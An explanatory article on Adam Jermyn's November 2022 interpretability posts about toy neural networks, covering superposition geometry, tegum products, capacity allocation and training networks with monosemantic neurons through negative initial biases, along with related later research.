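# Adam Jermyn's Toy-Model Interpretability Posts of November 2022

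## Background: Anthropic's superposition paper and the first follow-up, September and October 2022

In November 2022 Adam Jermyn published three posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, about neural networks small enough that a person can hope to work out what every part does. He wrote the first, "Toy Models and Tegum Products" (4 November), alone. It is about why such networks sometimes divide their internal space into separate compartments. The second (18 November) summarizes *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), a paper on training networks whose neurons each stand for one thing. Jermyn wrote the paper with Nicholas Schiefer of the AI company Anthropic and Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote the third post, "Multi-Component Learning and S-Curves" (30 November), with Buck Shlegeris of the safety research group Redwood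 Research. It offers an explanation of training runs that stall for a long time and then improve all at once.

The three posts are about what researchers can learn from networks small enough to solve about how large ones store and learn features. Researchers have no full list of what a language model has learned to recognize, so they can't check a theory of its internals against the truth. In a toy model, the experimenter invents the data and knows the right answer in advance, though that answer may hold only for the toy model.

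Jermyn was moving from astrophysics into AI safety at the time. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which he co-wrote with Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, lists him at the Flatiron Institute. According to the Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D* page, he was a fellow at the institute from 2019 to 2022 and then an independent researcher. He later joined Anthropic, where he was a core contributor to *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues.

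### Features, neurons and superposition

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, layer by layer. Each number is the activation of one neuron, and a list of m numbers is a point in an m-dimensional space. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network may represent in that space, such as a curve or a floppy ear for an image classifier, or a mention of a particular person for a language model. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic, prompted Jermyn's posts. It rests on the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. Under this hypothesis, each feature has an *embedding vector*, and the network's internal state is the sum of the vectors of the features present, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present.

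Sometimes these directions line up with neurons. For example, some neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, respond only to curves. Such a neuron is *monosemantic*, and its activation is enough to tell whether the input contains a curve. A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated features, so you can't tell which of them is present from its activation alone. Monosemantic neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

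Superposition is one explanation. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, but with some *interference*, meaning that an active feature partly triggers the directions of others. Interference is less of a problem when features are *sparse*, meaning rarely present, because two features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition, though. As Scherlis and colleagues point out, a network could keep all its features at right angles and still have polysemantic neurons if the feature directions are not aligned with the neurons' axes.

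### The toy model

Others had proposed superposition before; Elhage and colleagues built a network in which they could watch it happen. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. A matrix W compresses the input to a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx, and column i of W is the embedding vector of feature i. The transpose of the same matrix expands h back to n numbers. The network then adds a bias b, one trainable constant per output, and applies a ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone:

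x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to make the loss as small as possible:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a weight on the errors in reconstructing it.

Without the ReLU, the best such network stores the m most important features at right angles and drops the others. This is much like principal component analysis, a standard statistical method of compression. With the ReLU, the network does the same on dense inputs. As the inputs become sparser, it learns to store extra features, with the less important ones sharing space first and the most important ones last.

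The gain is easiest to see with two features and one dimension. W = [1, 0] gives the dimension to the first feature and drops the second. W = [1, −1] represents both as an *antipodal pair*, meaning that they point in opposite directions along a line. With this pair, h = x₁ − x₂, and with no bias the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct because the ReLU changes the second output from −0.8 to 0. If only the second is active, at 0.6, the outputs are 0 and 0.6, which is also correct. But if both are active at those strengths, h is 0.2 and the outputs are 0.2 and 0, so only the difference between the features is recovered. If the two features were equally strong, both outputs would be 0.

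Whether the pair is better than dropping one feature therefore depends on how often both features are active. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is present, and let the two be equally important. The pair's expected squared error is p²/3, since it makes errors only when both features are present. Dropping one feature gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4, even when the bias fills in that feature's average value. The pair's error is about nineteen times smaller than this at p = 0.05 and four times larger at p = 1.

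Elhage and colleagues compared the losses of such arrangements across many levels of sparsity and importance, and found that the best arrangement switches abruptly where one loss curve crosses another. They call this a phase change, and they saw it in the networks they trained too. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-in-one case exactly, leaving out the bias, and found that some of the transitions are smooth. He also found an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues had missed, in which two features that are both common and important get nearly the same vector and the network returns something like their average.

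For larger networks, it helps to split the expected loss by the number of active features. When features are very sparse, nearly all inputs have one active feature or none. An input with none adds to the loss only if a bias is positive. With one active feature, the ReLU removes negative interference, and a slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference. If all stored features have vectors of length 1, equal importance and no bias, the remaining problem is to space points on a sphere to limit interference between them. This is close to the Thomson problem of how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel each other.

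### Triangles, pentagons and tegum products

The features were regularly spaced. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, varying the sparsity. They estimated the number of features learned from the total squared length of the embedding vectors, and divided 30 by that number to get the dimensions per feature. As sparsity rose, this ratio fell unevenly, staying at 1 and then, over a wide range, at 1/2, where the features had formed antipodal pairs.

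To look at features one at a time, they defined a "dimensionality" for each, the fraction of a dimension that it takes up:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is the vector Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The top measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the bottom measures how much all the features, itself included, share its direction. In an antipodal pair each feature gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Features that the network had not learned sat at 0, and many of the others clustered at a handful of fractions, each with its own shape:

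| Fraction of a dimension | Shape | Features and dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 |
| 2/3 | Triangle | 3 in 2 |
| 1/2 | Antipodal pair | 2 in 1 |
| 2/5 | Pentagon | 5 in 2 |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism (a cube-like solid with one face twisted) | 8 in 3 |

These small shapes appear in a 30-dimensional space because the networks built large arrangements out of small ones. Five electrons on an ordinary sphere settle into a triangular bipyramid, with three around the equator and one at each pole. Five features in three dimensions would average 3/5 of a dimension each, but the experiments showed features at 2/3 and 1/2, with no cluster at 3/5. This is what one would expect if the equator is a triangle in its own plane and the poles are an antipodal pair on an axis at right angles to it. In this construction, which geometers call a *tegum product*, the space divides into mutually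 orthogonal subspaces, each holding its own group of vectors, so features in different groups cannot interfere. To explain why training would favor it, Elhage and colleagues suggested only that having many features interfere at once might greatly increase the loss. Jermyn took up this question on 4 November.

The geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" to Anthropic's researchers, who thought there was a good chance that it was at least partly peculiar to the toy model. They expected real networks to show superposition and a mix of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, but were much less sure about the shapes and the training behavior. That caution looks right, since the cleanest shapes came from features that were all independent, equally important and equally rare. When they made one feature in a pentagon much rarer than the rest, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs with the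 fifth feature at zero. When they made features occur together, training tended to place those features at right angles. The loss sometimes dropped suddenly during training as features jumped from one fraction of a dimension to another, so the researchers suspected that smooth learning curves in larger models consist of many small jumps.

The basic results were easy to reproduce. Researchers at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI did so independently, and their comments appear at the end of the paper. In another comment there, Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer reported that they had replicated several of the results and then looked for ways to train toy networks without polysemantic neurons. They found that, at least in some limits, this may be possible without increasing the loss. Elhage and colleagues had removed superposition from their own toy models by penalizing the hidden activations, but this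 increased the loss.

### Capacity as a budget

Jermyn's first published work on the subject was the capacity paper, which its authors announced on the Alignment Forum on 7 October, about three weeks after Anthropic's. Besides Adam Scherlis, Kshitij Sachan and Jermyn, they were Joe Benton and Shlegeris. Their *capacity* is Anthropic's dimensionality under another name, with top and bottom multiplied by ‖Wᵢ‖²:

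Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

A feature's capacity lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all the features together cannot exceed the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues therefore treat training as allocating a limited total capacity among features. If an extra hundredth of a dimension would lower the loss more for feature A than for feature B, moving it from B to A improves the network, so the original allocation was not optimal. At the optimum, all features with a capacity strictly between 0 and 1 must have the same marginal benefit. A feature with a capacity of 1 can have a higher marginal benefit, because its capacity cannot increase, and a feature with a capacity of 0 can have a lower one.

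Whether features share dimensions then depends on how much each small increase in a feature's capacity reduces the loss. If each increase helps less than the last, spreading capacity across features lowers the loss, and superposition appears. If each increase helps more than the last, every feature ends up with a whole dimension or with nothing. The argument assumes only that extra capacity never makes the loss worse and that some matrix W exists for every allocation within the total capacity available. It also explains why many features in Anthropic's experiments stayed at a capacity of exactly 0 or 1.

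To calculate the returns, Scherlis and colleagues needed a model that they could solve by hand. Theirs has to compute a single number, y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has fewer neurons than there are features, and its output is the sum of its neurons' squared activations plus a bias. So where Anthropic's model recovers compressed data, this one does a calculation with too few neurons. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and with the bias at its best value, the expected loss is

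(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first sum is the error from giving features the wrong weight, and the second is interference. The number k is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴, and it grows as features become sparser. When k is large, representing each feature properly matters more than avoiding interference.

Minimizing this loss gives a cutoff λ, which depends on the number of available dimensions. A feature with importance above λ gets a full dimension, one below 2λ/(k − 1) gets none, and those in between share dimensions. When k is 3 or less, no features share. If an active feature takes values spread evenly around zero, k equals 9/(5p), so sharing can occur only when features are active less than 60 percent of the time. At p = 0.05, k is 36, and features share if their importance is between about 0.06λ and λ.

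### One large block or many small ones

Scherlis and colleagues call an embedding *efficient* when it uses the whole budget, and proved that all efficient embeddings have the same general form, which they call *block-semi-orthogonal*. After a suitable rotation of the space and reordering of the features, the matrix W consists of blocks along its diagonal with zeros everywhere else. Each block represents a group of features with its own subspace. Within a block, the vectors spread out evenly in all directions, which means that the block is a multiple of a semi-orthogonal matrix, one whose rows are at right angles and have length 1. Anthropic's tegum products are the case with many small blocks, one for each triangle or antipodal pair.

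The theorem doesn't determine the number of blocks, and the two models differ in it. In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions are in one large block. Block size matters for interpreting a network because, if the blocks are small, one can choose axes so that each neuron mixes only a few features, and an antipodal pair becomes a single neuron with two meanings. In a large block, neurons mix many features whatever axes one chooses.

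Scherlis and colleagues base their explanation on the lengths of the vectors. Inside any block, a feature's squared length is proportional to its capacity, and the capacities add up to the block's dimension, which is a whole number. A single large block allows any division of capacity, but every squared length must be proportional to capacity on the same scale. Small blocks can each have their own scale, but they restrict the division of capacity, since an antipodal pair has exactly one dimension to split and a triangle has two. In the quadratic model, the best squared lengths are proportional to capacity anyway, so using one large block has no disadvantage. They conjecture that in Anthropic's model this constraint on lengths may be a disadvantage that small blocks reduce. They did not derive this from Anthropic's loss function, and the conjecture does not identify which kinds of loss should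 favor many subspaces over one.

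## 4 November 2022: why features divide into separate subspaces

Scherlis and colleagues had tried to explain small blocks by the lengths of the embedding vectors. In "Toy Models and Tegum Products", Jermyn considers only the angles. He argues that whether features divide into separate subspaces depends on how the loss weighs overlaps between them. If a few severe overlaps add less to the loss than many slight ones, dividing the space lowers the loss. His original calculation was wrong and his correction has problems too, but exact mathematical results support much of the idea.

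### Fewer overlaps or milder ones

Suppose a network has to fit n features into d dimensions, with n larger than d. It can spread all the features across the whole space, or it can divide the space into k mutually orthogonal subspaces, each with d/k dimensions and n/k features. With k = 1 there is no division. Jermyn wanted to find the k with the lowest loss.

He assumed a loss that adds up a penalty for every pair of features:

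L = Σᵢ≠ⱼ ℓ(cos θᵢⱼ)

Here θᵢⱼ is the angle between two embedding vectors. Its cosine is 0 when the vectors are orthogonal and 1 when they point the same way. The penalty ℓ is zero for orthogonal vectors and grows with the overlap. All features are equally important.

Pairs in different subspaces are orthogonal and add nothing. Each subspace contains about (n/k)²/2 pairs, so the k subspaces together contain about n²/2k. If ε is the typical cosine within a subspace, then

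L ≈ n² ℓ(ε) / 2k

Doubling k halves the number of interfering pairs, but it also raises ε, even though every subspace still has n/d features per dimension. This is because large spaces have disproportionately more room for nearly orthogonal directions than small ones.

To estimate ε, Jermyn used the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about fitting many points into few dimensions. In the form he used, it guarantees that m vectors fit into D dimensions with no cosine larger than ε₀√(ln m / D), where ε₀ is a constant. Putting in n/k vectors and d/k dimensions gives

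ε = ε₀ √(k ln(n/k) / d)

The last quantity is α = d ln ℓ / d ln ε, the sensitivity of the loss to interference. It is the percentage by which the penalty ℓ rises when the overlap ε rises by 1 percent. If the penalty is a power of the overlap, α is the exponent.

α determines how the penalty for many slight overlaps compares with the penalty for one severe overlap. At α = 1, a hundred pairs that each overlap by 0.1 have a total penalty of 10, while a single pair that overlaps completely has a penalty of 1. At α = 2, both penalties are 1. At α = 3, the hundred pairs have a total penalty of only 0.1, while the single pair's is still 1. A low α therefore favors many small subspaces, which have few interfering pairs but severe overlaps. A high α favors one large subspace, where nearly all pairs interfere slightly.

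### Bhatt's question and the missing cubic term

Jermyn first found the best k by setting the derivative of the loss to zero, which gave k = n e^(α/(2−α)). A commenter, Aryan Bhatt, asked whether an inequality in the post was the wrong way round. Bhatt also asked why k rises with α in this formula when the text of the post has it falling. Jermyn agreed about the inequality. While looking into the other question, he found that he had used a simplified version of the lemma that holds only for small ε. The fuller version has a cubic term:

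ε²/2 − ε³/3 ≥ 4 ln m / D

With this term he could no longer solve for k by hand, so he struck out the formula and replaced it with numerical curves for n = 100,000 and d = 10,000.

The struck-out formula could not have given a usable answer anyway. For α between 0 and 2, the exponent is positive, so k is larger than n. At α = 1, the formula gives about 272,000 subspaces in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Within the possible range, the loss falls all the way to k = d. Above α = 2, the formula can give a possible k, but that k maximizes the loss. Any optimum between the two extremes therefore depends entirely on the cubic term.

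The post shows the corrected results only as plots, so the numbers below come from solving the equation directly, treating the lemma as an equality and setting the penalty to ε^α. Each loss is given as a multiple of the loss without any division into subspaces.

| Subspaces (k) | Dimensions in each | ε | Loss at α = 1 | Loss at α = 2 | Loss at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
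| 10 | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 1.35 | 11 |

For α = 1 the best k is about 49. For α = 2 it is about 7, though the loss there is only 7 percent lower than with no division. For α above about 2.1, including α = 3, it is best not to divide the space. Jermyn's plots show the same trend, and he concluded that his interpretation still held.

### Subspaces too large to explain the shapes

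The corrected argument fails to explain the small shapes it was meant to explain. The left side of the inequality has a maximum of 1/6, at ε = 1. With Jermyn's values of n and d, the equation therefore has no solution once k is above about 55. This means every subspace must have at least about 180 dimensions, and one of that size holds about 1,800 features. The shapes that Elhage and colleagues found have only one to three dimensions.

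Jermyn took this limit to mean that the overlaps had become so large that no information was left. But the lemma only guarantees that certain arrangements exist. Other good arrangements, such as an antipodal pair, can exist in cases the lemma doesn't cover.

The lemma also makes large subspaces look worse than they are, because it bounds the largest overlap in a subspace, while the loss adds up all the overlaps. When the space isn't divided, the bound is about 0.10, but the root-mean-square cosine between random directions in 10,000 dimensions is 0.01.

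### Nanda's guess and the exact answer

In a comment, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda restated the argument without the lemma. He considered 1,000 vectors in 100 dimensions. Putting 500 of them in the first 50 dimensions and 500 in the rest makes 500² pairs orthogonal, but makes the overlaps within each half larger. Dividing the vectors this way minimizes the number of overlaps, while spreading them over all the dimensions minimizes the worst overlap. Nanda expected some kind of conservation law for the total interference, so that the loss function determines only how it is distributed.

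Nanda was still unsure why the best way to get many orthogonal pairs is a tegum product. Jermyn replied that orthogonal vectors imply disjoint subspaces. Nanda countered with the example of eight vectors in a plane, spaced 45 degrees apart. Each vector is orthogonal to two others, yet the eight do not split into mutually orthogonal groups.

Jermyn accepted this and compared two arrangements by counting orthogonal pairs. Counting each pair in both orders, a tegum product with k subspaces has n²(1 − 1/k) such pairs. If the vectors instead form n/d sets, each orthogonal within itself but at arbitrary angles to the others, there are only nd pairs. In Nanda's example with two subspaces, the counts are 500,000 and 100,000. Jermyn noted that a third arrangement might do better still. Nanda guessed that the best arrangement has d orthogonal directions with n/d vectors along each, and he found it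 odd that Anthropic's networks formed two- and three-dimensional subspaces instead.

Mathematicians had already settled much of this. When the penalty is a power of the overlap, Jermyn's loss is what they call the frame potential, the sum of |cos θ|^α over all pairs of unit vectors. At α = 2 it obeys a conservation law of the kind Nanda expected. If each pair is counted in both orders, the sum of squared cosines is at least n²/d − n. Vectors spread evenly over the whole space reach this minimum. Vectors divided among separate subspaces also reach it, however many subspaces there are, as long as the vectors are spread evenly within each subspace and every subspace has the same number of features per dimension.

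For a lower α, |cos θ|^α is at least cos²θ, because no cosine is larger than 1 in size. The two are equal only if the cosine is 0, 1 or −1. The loss therefore has the same minimum, n²/d − n, but reaches it only if every pair of vectors is either orthogonal or on the same line. When n is a multiple of d, this means n/d features lie on each of d perpendicular lines, as Nanda guessed. In *The minimizers of the p-frame potential* (2019), Xu and Xu credit this result to Ehler and Okoudjou. *Minimization of the Probabilistic p-frame Potential* (2011) contains a similar theorem for probability distributions over vectors.

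In Jermyn's plots n is ten times d, so this result applies to them. For every α below 2, the best number of subspaces is 10,000, with ten features on each line. At α = 1 that arrangement has a loss of 450,000, counting each pair once, while the corrected estimate is about 82 million at its best k. The optimum near 49 comes from the estimate, not from the loss itself.

Jermyn's broader claim does better. Xu and Xu also solved the case with one more feature than there are dimensions, for every α below 2. For four features in three dimensions, the best arrangement depends on α as follows:

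- Below about 1.58, two features share a line and the other two each have their own. This makes three subspaces.
- Between about 1.58 and 1.71, three features form a triangle in a plane and the fourth has its own line, which makes two subspaces.
- Above about 1.71, all four form a tetrahedron in a single space.

As α rises, the subspaces become fewer and larger, as Jermyn argued, and the shapes are ones Anthropic saw. This is better evidence for the idea than the curves in the post.

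### Sparse inputs, dense inputs and the ReLU

To connect α with Anthropic's experiments, Jermyn used their expansion of the loss by the number of active features:

L = Σᵢ (1−S)ⁱ Sⁿ⁻ⁱ Lᵢ

where S is the sparsity and Lᵢ is the loss from inputs with exactly i active features. When features are very sparse, L ≈ L₀ + (1−S)L₁. The biases then become negative and cancel small interference, so the network only has to avoid overlaps large enough to get past them. Jermyn concluded that sparse inputs correspond to a large α and therefore to few, large subspaces.

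At the other extreme, nearly every feature is active and L ≈ (1−S)ⁿLₙ. All pairs interfere at once, and reducing the average interference matters more than avoiding the worst cases. Jermyn took this to correspond to a small α and many small subspaces.

Jermyn pointed out that this fits Anthropic's results, where subspaces gain dimensions as features become sparser. The sequence from antipodal pairs to pentagons to square antiprisms does follow this pattern, since these shapes have one, two and three dimensions and give each feature progressively less room. Triangles and tetrahedra fit less well. They also have two and three dimensions, but they give each feature more room than a pair does, and the networks gave features more room when inputs were denser. On very dense inputs, the networks stored only as many features as they had dimensions and dropped the rest, which his model cannot do because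 it has to embed every feature.

Jermyn's model also doesn't account for the sign of the interference. In the lemma and in the frame potential, a cosine of −1 is as bad as a cosine of 1, so an antipodal pair has the worst possible overlap. In Anthropic's network, however, the ReLU removes the interference between an antipodal pair whenever only one feature is active.

This difference may explain why Anthropic's networks put two features on a line rather than ten. The frame potential is the same whichever way the features on a line point. With a ReLU, two features can share a line by pointing in opposite directions, but a third would have to point the same way as one of them. This explanation would fit the wide range of sparsity over which the networks used antipodal pairs, though Jermyn's post does not derive it.

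### Spectral theory and the number of blocks

Later work has made the geometry of these toy models more precise. In *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues trained Anthropic's toy model 3,200 times with 1,024 features, varying the sparsity and the number of dimensions (from 16 to 512). In nearly all runs, the features' capacities added up to almost exactly the number of dimensions.

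They then proved that if the capacities add up to exactly the number of dimensions, every feature's embedding vector is an eigenvector of the matrix F = WWᵀ, meaning that F stretches the vector without turning it. F has one row and column per dimension. Each feature's capacity is at most its "leverage score", a quantity defined from F, and these scores always add up to the number of dimensions. If the capacities have the same total, each must equal its leverage score, which happens only when the embedding vector is an eigenvector. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues, or stretching factors, are orthogonal, so features with different eigenvalues are in orthogonal subspaces. For unit vectors, the eigenvalue is 2 in an antipodal pair and 3/2 in a triangle.

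This doesn't explain why the blocks are small. The theorem allows both ten separate triangles and a single evenly spread group of 30 features in 20 dimensions, because both have the eigenvalue 3/2. As with the block theorem of Scherlis and colleagues, the number of blocks still has to be explained by the loss, which is where Jermyn looked for an explanation. The runs also followed the theorem less closely at high sparsity, where a few features were spread over several eigenspaces. Ivanov and colleagues confirmed only in toy models that networks use their full capacity.

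### When interference helps

Jermyn's loss treats any overlap between two features as harmful. That is reasonable for independent features, but features of real text are often correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's network realistic data. Each feature is one of the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words, and is active if that word appears in a given stretch of text.

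They found that interference between correlated words often helps reconstruction. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together, so if their vectors overlap, the presence of one is evidence for the other. The network reconstructs "Beatles" poorly when it is the only active word, but the surrounding words improve the reconstruction in 81 percent of the test samples that contain it. When similar words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppress the false signal.

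In the resulting geometry, the twelve months form a circle in calendar order, with no two at right angles, and words with related meanings form clusters. This looks quite different from a set of triangles and pairs. Researchers have found both circles and clusters in real language models. The geometry depends on how many dimensions the network has. In a smaller experiment with twelve features correlated in a ring, the network kept the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With between six and ten dimensions it switched to antipodal pairs, and with twelve it gave every feature its own direction.

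Nanda had assumed in his comment that interference would be much worse between correlated features than between uncorrelated ones. Elhage and colleagues had likewise found that anti-correlated features, which tend not to occur together, prefer to share a subspace. The new results show that this can reverse when a few broad patterns account for most of the correlations in the data. Jermyn's loss cannot represent this because its penalty depends only on the angle between two features, not on how often they occur together.

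### Looking for blocks in language models

The data can also produce orthogonal subspaces directly. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) trained a 12-dimensional version of Anthropic's toy model on 40 features in two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. The model represented the two groups in orthogonal subspaces, with superposition only within each group. Real text has many groups like this. For example, the possible values of the previous word form a group because only one can occur at a time.

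They then looked for such subspaces in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Their method rotates the model's internal space and divides it into subspaces, choosing the rotation that brings each data point close to its nearest neighbor within every subspace. They tested these subspaces on tasks where researchers already knew roughly how GPT-2 works. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effect of a given piece of information was in a few subspaces. On a scale where 0 means evenly spread and values near 1 mean highly concentrated, their subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation.

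This is the closest anyone has come to finding Jermyn's compartments in a real model. The subspaces separate information much better than chance. But the method can only return orthogonal subspaces, so the result doesn't show that the features in different subspaces were orthogonal to begin with.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Transformers learn factored representations* by using synthetic data. They trained small transformers on sequences that combined five independent hidden processes into a single stream of symbols. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The trained networks used about 10 and gave each process its own orthogonal subspace. Networks with 480 dimensions, enough to track every combination, gave similar results, so a shortage of space cannot be the reason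 for the separate subspaces. Orthogonal subspaces can evidently form without the trade-off that Jermyn described.

A direct test in a language model would need a reliable list of its features. Researchers usually get one from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a large dictionary of rarely active features, but the list depends partly on the dictionary's size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained such dictionaries on two large text-embedding models. About 70 percent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries reappeared in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. The other 30 percent did not, so a researcher measuring angles between those features could find different blocks at different dictionary sizes.

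## 18 November 2022: training networks whose neurons each stand for one feature

A dictionary of features is only necessary if the neurons are hard to read. Two weeks after the post on tegum products, Jermyn and colleagues reported an attempt to train networks with readable neurons. Their toy networks could solve the same task about equally well whether each neuron stood for one feature (monosemantic) or neurons stood for several (polysemantic), and the researchers found a way to steer training towards the monosemantic solutions.

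### The experiment

Each input begins as a list f of 512 features. A feature is present with probability 1/64 and then has a strength between 0 and 1, so an average input has eight active features. A fixed random matrix P compresses the list to 64 numbers, x = Pf, and the network sees only x. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, the network learns its own compression. Here the compression belongs to the data, as a stand-in for the way the world mixes many properties into what an observer sees. The network has one layer of neurons, usually 1,024 of them, and a linear output layer:

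y = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b)

With this design, Jermyn and colleagues could change the number of neurons without changing the number of features or the size of the input.

They used three tasks. In the main one, the feature decoder, the network must recover f from x, with squared error as the loss. In the re-projector task, it must predict a second random compression of the same features. In the absolute-value task, features can also be negative, and the network must output the absolute value of each one. They designed all three tasks to make the features useful, so they knew what a monosemantic neuron should respond to.

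To score a neuron, they switched on one feature at a time at full strength and divided the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all 512 features. A neuron scores 1 if it responds to a single feature and 0.5 if it responds equally to two. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999. They noted that the cutoff is arbitrary, but a large group of neurons scored almost exactly 1.

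### Equal loss with very different neurons

Jermyn and colleagues first trained decoders that differed only in their learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The final losses were practically the same, but at low learning rates many neurons were polysemantic, and most of these fired for most of the features. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and 5 had two. The other 4 features had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

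The pattern also held when some features were much more common than others, and with GeLU, a smoother alternative to the ReLU. So, at least in this toy setting, networks could have readable neurons without performing worse.

The researchers suspected that the two kinds of solution are in separate basins, meaning regions of low loss with no level path between them. Their evidence was that the number of monosemantic neurons mostly stopped changing once the loss had leveled off. A commenter suggested testing this directly by matching up the neurons of two trained networks and measuring the loss along the line between the networks. Jermyn replied that they had not tried it.

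### Starting from a negative bias

The bias distinguished the two kinds of neuron. Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and polysemantic ones had small positive biases.

As in Anthropic's toy model, the negative bias filters out weak interference. Random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/8, so when feature A is absent, eight other active features still produce a false signal of about 0.2 in a neuron that responds to A's direction. A is absent from 63 out of 64 inputs, so a weak signal is probably false and is best ignored.

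Jermyn and colleagues used this to choose the kind of solution in advance:

1. They shifted all the biases by −1 before training. The neurons' inputs are much smaller than 1 at that point, so no neuron fires and there is no gradient to learn from.
2. They applied weight decay to the biases alone, which moves them a little closer to zero at every step.
3. Once the biases were small enough, the strongest inputs got past them. Neurons began to fire and ordinary learning started.
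4. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so that the final network would minimize the task loss and nothing else.

The resulting decoders were highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, and the loss was about as low as before. The exact starting value hardly mattered as long as it was below about −√ε (−1/8 in the standard setup), where ε is the probability that a feature is present. In that range, between 30 and 50 percent of the neurons were monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 monosemantic neurons per feature.

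The standard way to get sparse activations is L1 regularization, which adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the activations. The best network that Jermyn and colleagues trained this way was about as monosemantic as the one with negative initial biases, and its loss was no lower. An L1 penalty changes the training objective, so a strong one hurts performance and a weak one leaves more polysemantic neurons. The bias method changes only the starting point of training, but it depends on a decay rate that suits the task. The researchers saw no reason not to combine the two methods.

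### The algorithm inside the decoder

The neurons were clean enough for Jermyn and colleagues to work out how these decoders operate. They separated the neurons with negative biases, which were mostly monosemantic, from those with positive biases, and plotted what each group contributed as one feature increased from 0 to full strength.

When a feature has one monosemantic neuron, the neuron contributes nothing until the feature reaches a strength of about 0.4, roughly twice the typical interference. Above that, its contribution rises linearly but stays below the true value, because the signal could always be false. A ReLU's output has only one bend, so using a single neuron involves a tradeoff between rejecting false signals and estimating strong ones accurately.

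A second neuron adds a second bend, at about 0.8. The output is then zero for weak signals, rises steeply for intermediate ones and closely follows the true value for strong ones. Together, the two neurons separate signals that are probably false from those that are probably real, and estimate the strength of the real ones. When the researchers made features four times rarer, the bends moved down to about 0.3 and 0.6. This fits the explanation, because rarer features interfere less often, so a signal of a given strength is more likely to be real.

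The positive-bias group contained 65 neurons in these decoders, nearly all of them highly polysemantic. Together they compute an almost perfectly linear function, which raises the output for each feature slightly in proportion to the feature's strength. This function is the closest approximation to the identity (the function that returns its input unchanged) that can pass through 64 dimensions. It can recover on average only 64/512, or 0.125, of a feature's strength, and Jermyn and colleagues measured slopes between 0.09 and 0.16. The function is useful because the best guess for a feature with a weak signal is a little above zero.

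The input has only 64 dimensions, so a linear function of it has a rank of at most 64, and many more neurons would add nothing. Jermyn and colleagues could not explain why there were 65 of these neurons instead of 64. A likely reason is that the output layer has no bias. The neurons' positive biases keep them above zero, where a ReLU is linear, but also add a constant to the output that the network has to cancel. If the function has rank 64 and there are only 64 neurons, their output vectors are independent, so no sum of them with positive weights can be zero; a 65th neuron makes this possible. The count was 33 for 32-dimensional inputs, which fits this explanation, and 130 for 128-dimensional inputs, one more than necessary.

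The networks that remained mostly polysemantic were another matter. Jermyn and colleagues tried several techniques on them and could not find the algorithm.

### More neurons than features

The re-projector behaved much like the decoder, but the absolute-value task was harder. More monosemantic networks had a lower loss on that task, but a negative starting bias produced them reliably only with slower decay or a high learning rate. The researchers' explanation was that the task takes longer to learn, so with fast decay the biases leave the useful range before the neurons have specialized. Very rare features caused the same problem in the decoder. With very common features, monosemantic neurons became scarcer as the average number of active features approached the 64 dimensions of the input, and there were almost none at twice that number.

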